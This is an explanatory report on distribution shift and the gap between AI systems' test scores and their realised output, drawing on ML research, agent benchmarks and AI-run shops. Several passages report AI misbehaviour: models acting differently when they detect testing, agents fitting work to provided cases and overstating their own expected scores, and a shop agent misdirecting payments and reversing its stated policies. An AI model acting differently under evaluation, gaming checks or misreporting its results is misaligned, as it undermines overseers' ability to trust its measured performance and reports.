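# Distribution shift and the realised output of automated tasks: the evidence and the economic models

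## What is distribution shift, and why does it lower performance?

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases an AI system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. For example, an insurer might train a claims-processing system on three years of claims by city drivers and then use it in a farming region. Many claims there will resemble the ones in the training data, but others will involve tractors, hail and barns, and the system will probably make more mistakes on those. This matters to economists because a task that goes wrong more often in use than in testing yields less than they would expect from the test score.

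### Training, test and deployment

The *training distribution* is the mix of cases a system learned from. The *test distribution* is the mix used to measure its performance before deployment. The *deployment distribution* is the mix it handles in actual use. Distribution shift is any difference between the deployment distribution and the training or test distribution.

Developers usually set aside a random part of the data they collected and test the finished system on it, so the training and test distributions match. They then assume that the deployment distribution matches too. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that this assumption underlies essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning. When it holds, a test score closely estimates performance in deployment, with a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point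 for 10,000 test cases. Adding more test cases of the same kind does not make the score a better guide to deployment if the assumption fails. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as the failure of this "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) assumption.

In this report, a "test" is always an evaluation before use. Machine-learning papers often use "test time" more broadly, for any moment when a trained model runs. For example, *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) uses error "at test time" to mean error in the new setting, which it calls the target domain. It calls the old setting the source domain.

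The *deployment gap* is performance measured before use minus performance on the cases that arise in use. An automated task's *realised output* is the value it yields to a business after errors, checking and rework. The *performance-to-output mapping* is the function that turns a performance measure, such as accuracy, into realised output, and it need not be linear.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

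Here x is an input, such as a photograph or a claim file, and y is its correct answer. The distribution p(x) describes how common each input is, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

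In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal displeasure but becomes slang for something good, so a system that sorts customer reviews misclassifies those that use it. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for detecting shift, gives a medical example in which the official definition of sepsis changes from the SIRS criteria to the SOFA criteria, so the same patient chart can require a different label.

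*Label shift* means that the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes but the distribution of cases behind each answer, p(x | y), does not. Influenza, for example, looks the same all year, but far more coughing patients have it in January than in July. The best guess for a given cough therefore changes with the season. Because label shift usually also changes p(y | x), the categories of distribution shift overlap.

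A firm can detect covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, without knowing any right answers. Pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so the firm has to check the system's answers to find it.

### A worked example

Suppose the claims system decides 96% of familiar claims correctly and 60% of *novel cases*, meaning cases unlike those well represented in its training data. If q is the share of novel cases, then

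accuracy = (1 − q) × 96% + q × 60%.

The insurer tests the system on a sample in which 5% of the claims are novel. In actual use, 25% of the claims are novel. Later the insurer rewrites some policy terms, so a few decisions that used to be right are now wrong, and accuracy on familiar claims falls to 94%.

| Setting | Novel cases | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, novel | Overall accuracy | Deployment gap |
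|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | 5% | 96% | 60% | 94.2% | |
| In use, old rules | 25% | 96% | 60% | 87.0% | 7.2 points |
| In use, new rules | 25% | 94% | 60% | 85.5% | 8.7 points |

The fall in accuracy from 94.2% to 87.0% comes from covariate shift. It equals the change in the share of novel cases times the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of case, or 0.20 × 36 = 7.2 points. If the system had been equally accurate on both kinds, the new mix would not have lowered its accuracy. The rule change is concept shift, and it lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points (0.75 × 2). Such changes accumulate the longer a system runs on old training data.

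A drop in accuracy of seven or nine percentage points more than doubles the number of errors, from 58 wrong decisions per thousand claims on the test to 130 in use and 145 after the rule change. The financial cost of those extra errors depends on the claims and on who catches the errors.

An insurer that anticipated the shift could reweight its test results to match the future mix of claims, but it would have little data on novel cases. A test of 1,000 claims would contain only 50 of them, and if the system got 60% of those right, its true accuracy on novel cases could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The forecast accuracy in deployment would then range from about 84% to 90%, even if the insurer knew the future mix exactly and the rules didn't change.

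### Why systems do worse on unfamiliar cases

The example takes the 60% as given, but thin training data can produce a figure like that. Training adjusts a system to reduce its average error over the training cases. If one claim in a thousand is for hail damage to barns, errors on those claims barely affect the average, and the system has few examples to learn from. *Coverage* is how densely a system's reliable knowledge fills the range of possible tasks, and a novel case falls where coverage is thin. Large language models have wide coverage because they learn from enormous bodies of text. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, they handle mild covariate shift fairly well, but their performance can drop abruptly when the inputs move to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

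The inputs that models receive in real use do change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The study grouped the English prompts by date, type of user and place, and compared the groups with MAUVE, a similarity score on which values near zero mean that two bodies of text differ greatly. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while prompts from different places scored 0.05.

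They then fine-tuned small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on one group's prompts and compared each with a version of the same model trained on data that matched the evaluation prompts. A judge model preferred the matched version's answer 73% of the time on average. This shows that matching data helped models of that size, but it does not mean accuracy fell by 73%, since a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin.

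Even a model trained on plentiful data can learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a standard example in which the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and the camels on sand, so a model may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many apparently separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem.

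A medical example shows why an ordinary test misses the effect of distribution shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink was an excellent clue, even in a random test sample. In use, the system would have to help with the diagnosis before a doctor had marked the lesion, when the ink would not yet be there.

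A model can have good average accuracy while relying on shortcuts that fail in some cases. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that standard training reached only 57.3% accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. Rebalancing the training data towards cases that broke the pattern raised this to 80.8%, so the weakness could be at least partly corrected once it had been identified.

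Larger models that handle both text and images may also rely on misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two such models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on rising proportions of images with misleading cues. Accuracy improved on those images but fell on ordinary ones. The most likely explanation is that the cues had been helping the models with ordinary images.

### Models that tie on the test

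Any system that did well on the skin-lesion images would have had to use the ink. In other cases, several models fit the training data equally well, some for sound reasons and some through shortcuts, and their test scores don't show which is which. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that the training procedure could return many different models with about the same test performance.

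Researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point. All fifty scored close to 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the original test was almost no help in predicting its rank on the pixelated one.

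D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical model meant for real clinics, which detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions, again differing only in the seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more from one another on these images than on the standard test. They also differed in *calibration*, the match between a system's confidence and its chance of being right on a given case. Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras were calibrated quite differently on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but chance would not readily explain how much more the versions differed on them.

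This result makes output harder to forecast. An insurer could train two claims systems in the same way and measure 94.2% for both in testing, then get 87% from one and 82% from the other in use. The size of the drop would depend on the particular trained system as well as on the shift.

### Tuning to the test, and the re-made ImageNet

A test score can also be too high without any shift. Developers try many variants of a system and keep whichever scores best, and some of the best scores are due to luck. Test cases may also leak into the training data, so the system has already been trained on the answers. Either way, the score drops on new cases from the same distribution.

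In the 2010s many researchers suspected that this had happened to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image recognition. Recht and colleagues checked by rebuilding the test. They collected 10,000 new images from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures.

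Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 83% to 72%, a loss that the researchers equated with about five years of progress in the field. (This is a gap between two tests, and neither of them is deployment.)

The researchers split the drop into an adaptivity gap (tuning to the old test), a distribution gap (a real difference between old and new images) and sampling error. The samples were too large for sampling error to explain much. Tuning also fits the results poorly, because the newest models lost the least accuracy, even though they followed the longest period of tuning to the same test. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test was associated with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This leaves the distribution gap as the main explanation. The new images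 were apparently a little harder, and when the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old scores.

Tuning therefore mattered little on these two benchmarks, though it may matter more on others. It is more worrying that a small shift was enough to lower accuracy by more than ten points, even though a careful team had used the original documentation to try to reproduce the distribution. A business that deploys a system in a new region makes no such attempt, so the shift it faces could be larger.

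### When deployment changes the cases

A system's own predictions can also cause distribution shift. For example, when a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce *performative* predictions, which influence the outcome they aim to predict. If nobody notices the influence, it looks like ordinary distribution shift.

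They use a map, D(θ), to represent the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The relevant measure of a model in use is its *performative risk*, which is its average loss on D(θ). A test before deployment instead measures the loss on cases that arose without the model.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues about a biased coin also applies to loans. Suppose 70% of a risky group would default if the bank treated everyone alike, and that every ten points by which the bank's score exceeds 50% add one point to the actual default rate. The bank fits its model to past data and scores the group at 70%, and the default rate rises to 72%. The bank retrains and scores the group at 72%, and the rate rises to 72.2%. After a few more rounds, the score and the default rate both settle at about 72.2%, and retraining no longer changes the model. Such a model is *performatively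 stable*. In general, retraining converges like this if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model.

A stable score does not necessarily minimise prediction error. Suppose there is a safe group that mirrors the risky one, with a default rate of 30%. The score for the risky group that minimises squared error, taking into account the score's own effect on defaults, is then 75%, although only 72.5% of the group would default under it. More extreme scores push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey, call this steering, as opposed to learning. A model can therefore become more accurate in use by making borrowers worse off.

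People may also deliberately change the input to get a different decision. Claimants and repair shops learn which descriptions get paid quickly, and write accordingly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, describes this behaviour with the same formalism.

Economists identified this problem first. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued against using statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The relationships in such a model depend on decisions that firms and households make based on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes the relationships too. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. While average inflation stays steady, surprise inflation coincides with higher output, and the trade-off looks stable in the data. If a government tries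 to exploit it by raising inflation permanently, people come to expect the higher rate and the gain in output disappears.

Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short run, but he argued that this success was no evidence of what would happen under a different policy. A good test score has the same weakness when the system will change how people behave. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) connects this argument to machine learning, noting that taking action can change the facts from which a model was derived.

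Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast makes it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without jumps. The loan score that settles at 72.2% is an example.

### A bound on the loss, and why it is loose

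None of these mechanisms comes with a size attached. Learning theory offers a ceiling. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the error rate in a new domain is at most the error rate in the old one, plus a measure of how different the two domains look, plus a term for how far any single model can serve both. In symbols, for a model h from a class of models H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S and ε_T are a model's error rates in the source and target domains. Two models in the class may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, a low error rate in the source domain does not guarantee a low one in the target domain.

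The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two models disagree, so its error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus their rate of disagreement. That rate of disagreement can exceed the rate in the old domain by at most half the divergence. In the old domain, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

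The bound is attractive because measuring the divergence takes only inputs from the new domain, not right answers. But the bound can be loose. For the claims system before the rule change, suppose the claims within each group, familiar and novel, look the same as before. Two models that agree on every familiar claim and disagree on every novel one would then disagree on 5% of the test cases and 25% of the cases in use. If the class of models contains such a pair, half the divergence is 20 points, and the bound on the error rate is 5.8% + 20% + λ, or 25.8% before λ. The true error rate is 13.0%. The bound is higher because it must also hold for a system that gets every familiar claim right and every novel one wrong.

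Real use adds a further term, because a firm can estimate the divergence only from samples. With V for the flexibility of the model class (its "VC dimension"), m for the number of unlabelled cases from each domain, and δ for the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, the extra term is

4 × √((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m).

With a V of only 100, 10,000 claims from each domain and a 5% risk, the term is 1.78, or 178 percentage points, although an error rate cannot exceed 100%. With a million claims from each domain, it falls to about 22 points. For modern neural networks, V typically exceeds the number of parameters, which can be in the billions.

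Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published bounds on error in a new domain and found that none of the original papers had computed the full value of its bound. Most of the bounds contain λ or a similar term, which nobody can estimate without labelled cases from the new domain. They then computed four promising bounds for recognising digits and classifying X-rays, under favourable conditions in which only the inputs shifted and the domains overlapped. All four came out above 100% error. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation, so the approach has some promise, but it is still far from providing a forecast of error.

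*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises earlier theoretical results for assuming that each input has one fixed right answer. The paper lets the right answer vary, since two claims with identical paperwork can deserve different decisions because of a fact missing from both files.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made a different criticism of such bounds in *Accuracy on the Line*. Even when the bounds hold, they only limit the range of accuracy and don't predict any pattern within it, though the data often show one. The researchers trained thousands of image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to the neural networks of the day, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6%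 of the variation between models on the re-made ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

On this evidence, models that score higher on the original test also score higher in the new setting, and the ImageNet ranking did not survive the re-test by chance. But accuracy falls by an amount that depends on the shift, and nobody can draw the line relating old accuracy to new accuracy without first scoring some models on labelled cases from the new setting. The line is therefore more useful for choosing between systems than for predicting how much accuracy the chosen one will lose.

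Even choosing between models by their scores on familiar data can go wrong. Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to the trend that models with higher scores on familiar data also do better on new data. The starkest was in tissue slides from breast-cancer patients, where models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. The results for the fifty ResNets also suggest that this choice is unreliable. A trend across weak and strong models is little help in choosing between models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point, as those of rival products often do.

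Later work found cases where the line slopes downwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed on several datasets that the models that score best before a shift can be among the worse ones after it, so a buyer who chooses by test score will miss the best model. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one cause, which is the combination of wrong labels in the training data and shortcuts. On satellite images with wrong labels, the relationship turned negative, but it stayed positive if training stopped before the model had memorised those labels.

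Two papers question how much the original finding proves. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful, so models that rely on shortcuts still score well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found coherent subsets of the shifted data in which the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data breaks down, although it appears to hold when all the cases are pooled. An insurer whose new region resembled one of those subsets would not see the problem in the pooled figure.

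Tools exist for predicting accuracy on new, unlabelled data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared them, found that they fail on datasets where groups of cases differ by a strong shortcut. They did reasonably well on groups without such a shortcut, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

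## How far do language models and AI agents fall below their test scores?

Nobody can yet calculate a deployment gap in advance, so researchers have to measure it. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's results in pre-release tests and its performance in use. It adds a cause that was absent from the insurer's claims system, which is that language models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. A model that behaves differently in a test can have a gap even when the test cases are the same as those in deployment.

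Most of the results below compare two tests, one closer to real use, so they measure the deployment gap only indirectly. Several concern AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

### Engineering work on unseen cases

The most detailed measurement comes from Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train and test AI systems. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set agents 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. An agent has between 4 and 18 hours for each task and is given some example cases. The researchers then score the submitted work on hidden cases. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times.

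A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is the estimated best attainable result. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers could score the same finished work by the same formula on the provided and hidden cases. Scores fell from about 43% on the provided cases to 26% on the hidden ones, a drop of 17.6 points. The three strongest models' scores fell from 64% to 48%. These models lost about as many points as the others, but only a quarter of their score, compared with two-fifths on average.

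Cole and colleagues also call this difference the deployment gap, although both of their scores come from tests. The size of the gap depended on how the provided cases related to the hidden ones.

| Provided cases, compared with the hidden ones | Tasks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 9 | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points |
| Different by design | 8 | 23.8 points |
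| Different by design, leaving out two transfer tasks | 6 | 9.0 points |

The two transfer tasks most resemble the insurer's move to a new region. In one, the agent develops a way to detect faulty bearings from their vibrations, and the researchers test it on machines that were not in the data. In the other, the agent develops a way to fill in the cloud-covered parts of satellite images, and the researchers test it on hidden images of new regions. The gap was 67 points on the bearing task and 70 on the satellite task. Every submission on the bearing task scored perfectly on the provided data, so testing on those data could not reveal the gap.

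Distribution shift cannot explain the 10.6-point gap on tasks whose cases the researchers all drew in the same way. On those tasks the agents had either tuned their work to the provided cases or left faults that those cases did not expose. Two tasks account for most of the gap, and the other seven average about 2 points. On one of the two, the agent had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. The re-made ImageNet showed little sign of such tuning, but the effect was large on some of these agent tasks. The 18-point average therefore combines the effects of distribution shift and tuning to the provided cases.

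Fitting to the examples is easiest to see in a task where agents write a program that rebuilds machine parts from drawings. The best program by Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced two example parts exactly. But on hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and zero for a bracket.

Scores on the provided cases were still a good guide to which model was better. The models' ranks on the provided and hidden cases had a correlation of 0.96. Argon was the exception, ranking fifth on the provided cases but eighth on the hidden ones. The gap between its two scores was 35 points, while every other model's was between 10 and 22. The provided cases also helped in choosing between attempts by the same model. Picking the attempt that scored best on them, out of eight, gained 6.4 points over picking at random, about half the gain from a perfect choice.

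The models were much worse at predicting how large the gap would be. After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the model a log of its work and had it forecast both scores. The average forecast gap was 5.5 points, less than a third of the real one. Forecasts of the hidden score were 21 points too high on average, and the models' 80% intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time. On two tasks, the researchers also gave agents an extra hour and told them to test every change against the provided cases, but the hidden scores did not improve. A firm therefore cannot rely on an agent's own assessment to decide how much to mark down a test result.

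These results come from tasks chosen to be hard. About 400 proposed tasks passed the automated checks, and the researchers kept 26. They rejected any task on which a leading agent came two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, so the gap on routine work might be smaller.

The average gap is also less certain than it looks. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.0 to 19.3 points, but the gap on individual tasks ranged from −3 to 70 points, so an interval that narrow can only describe these 21 tasks. If they were a random sample of engineering work, the interval would be roughly 8 to 28 points.

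### Requests as users write them

RealSWE isolates one difference between tests and use, which is how people word their requests. It builds on SWE-bench, the standard family of tests for coding agents. SWE-bench takes real problems that programmers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and counts a fix as a success if it passes a set of tests. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept the fix is a separate question.)

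The reports on GitHub tend to be long and careful. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 718 opening requests from developers' real sessions with coding agents. It found that 88% of the real requests contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark's descriptions.

The researchers cut down the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks so that the set matched the real requests. A language model then rewrote what was left in a casual style. The code to be fixed and the tests for success stayed the same.

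All seven models solved fewer tasks. Scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or 13.6% of the original score, and the relative loss varied only from 10.3% to 16.2% across models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. It also used slightly more computation per attempt, so its cost per solved task rose by about 23%, from 5.6 to 6.9 US cents.

Because each task exists in several versions, Kim and colleagues could find out which part of the change lowered success. Casual wording alone had no significant effect, and neither did leaving out the steps that reproduce a bug. But removing the *desired behaviour* (what the program should do instead) from bug reports lowered success by 8 points on average in the four models they examined. Success fell less overall for feature requests than for bug fixes (3.7 points against 9.1), probably because a feature request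 already describes what the user wants.

Some of this loss would probably remain even with a perfect model. A user might write only that a program crashes on empty input. Several repairs would stop the crash, but only one may pass the benchmark's tests. A human programmer would also have to guess or ask. Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools should ask, which could recover part of the loss without a better model. Their experiment did not allow questions, so it may overstate the drop for people who reply to an agent and correct it.

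The experiment also left out the strongest models of 2026. Those might infer more from the surrounding code, or they might lose about the same share of their score, as all seven tested models did. The ranking changed a little, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second, past a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task.

### Being right every time

A test score usually measures how often a model is right on one try. Many automated tasks need the model to be consistently right, because the same kind of case comes back every day and nobody wants to check each one.

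In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that changed details such as the names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

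The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

The fall is smaller than it would be if errors were random. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so with random errors it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors kept recurring on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it got right on only some tries. Consistent failures are easier for a business to deal with, since it can learn which cases always fail and give them to a person.

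Small differences on single answers became large under the stricter standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole groups. A buyer whose work requires consistency would be wrong to treat 91% and 98% as nearly the same.

Most of this fall comes from requiring sixteen right answers instead of one, rather than from distribution shift. The variants were about as hard as the originals. Shift may have contributed to some of the errors. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either missed a detail that the researchers had changed and answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, occurred in 73%.

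Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong, so the questions are not a sample of everyday use, although 16 of the 18 models tested came out after collection ended. People working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved on a single try. The researchers did not test people on repeats and variants, where people would also make slips.

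### Public and private code

SWE-bench scores may also overstate how well a model would do on a firm's own code. The benchmark draws on well-known public projects, and a model may have seen the code, or even the repair, in training. It would not have this advantage with a firm's code, which is usually private.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for this effect by disguising the familiar projects in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 tasks, for example by renaming parts of the code. Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model, and renaming lowered it more than any other single change. The models had apparently relied on familiar names, but unfamiliar names may also make any code harder to follow, in which case the drop overstates the role of memory.

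Another approach compares scores on an old benchmark and a newer one. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 80.0% on the newer SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. The review overstates "benchmark inflation" by attributing the whole of each difference to it. Kim and colleagues, who used both benchmarks, describe Pro's tasks as more difficult and drawn from larger and more complex projects, so even a model that had memorised nothing would score lower on them.

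The cleanest design compares public tasks with unreleased ones of the same difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building a matched private set and running both sets under identical conditions. It cites a study that did this for a question-answering benchmark. The private set passed four statistical checks of similarity to the public one, yet some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public set. The paper warns against using that figure to correct coding scores, because it comes from a different kind of task and is the largest gap found.

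A coding agent's public test score therefore probably overstates how well it would do on private code, but the only coding-specific figures for the gap also reflect harder tasks or more unusual names.

### A simulated shop and some real ones

Shops run by AI agents come closer to actual deployment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and trying not to run out of money.

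In early 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real self-service shop, a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people restocked the shelves. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

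The customers, who were Anthropic employees, caused many of these losses. They haggled with the agent, tried to trick it, and kept using whatever worked. Claimants might do the same with the insurer's system.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Because the models, tools and rules all changed, nobody can say how much each contributed, but the improvement shows that a business can narrow the gap by changing how it sets up the work.

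A second agent, acting as chief executive, was much less useful. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that this agent and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

People still had to help the agents in unusual situations. The two agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a machine, they persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

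Vending-Bench has since become more like the real shops. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a second version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Models can make money in such simulations. In a version where models competed against each other, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But designers can only add problems that someone has thought of, and few would have thought of the onion contracts. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

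Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026, with poor results so far. In April it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent with $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported early mistakes with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was still losing money in September, though its employees were content.

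The company also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. The agent obtained permits and advertised for staff without trouble, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory of earlier orders.

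*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, so the agent's realised output was negative even before rent and wages.

These cases establish that a model can handle most of the separate parts of a job and still fail at the job, because a few bad decisions cancel the profit from many good ones. But the losses do not measure how far the agents fell below their test scores. Neither of Anthropic's reports gives a simulated balance for the agent that ran its shop, and the later businesses used other models and sold other things. Plenty of new cafés also lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs ran no comparison shop with a human in charge.

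### Work that the tests leave out

Language models and AI agents have no test scores for much paid work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of about 10,000 of the tasks to the kinds of work in a government database of occupations, and human annotators agreed with the matches about 90% of the time.

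The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, and mainly on programming within it. They cover little other office work, even where people do most of it on a computer.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

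Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers favour work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to verify. A manager's task often has a vague goal and a result that nobody can judge for months, which makes it hard to test and may also make it hard to automate. If untested tasks are generally harder to automate, the average benchmark score overstates how well agents would do across the economy, even if each score is accurate for its own tasks.

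The comparison is an imperfect guide to that bias because it counts benchmark tasks, and one good test of legal work could be more informative than a thousand repetitive ones. Skills also carry over between fields, since an agent that can program can automate parts of accounting. The benchmarks touch 85% of the study's skill categories, compared with 57% of its categories of work. None of this measures how far an agent's performance would fall on a law firm's own files.

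### Why there is no single discount

The drops measured so far do not justify reducing every test score by a standard percentage, because each drop comes from a different comparison.

| Source | Comparison | Drop | Other influences on the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Provided and hidden cases | 17.6 points | Fitting to the provided cases |
| Kim and colleagues | Full reports and short requests | 6.4 points | Information that no model could recover |
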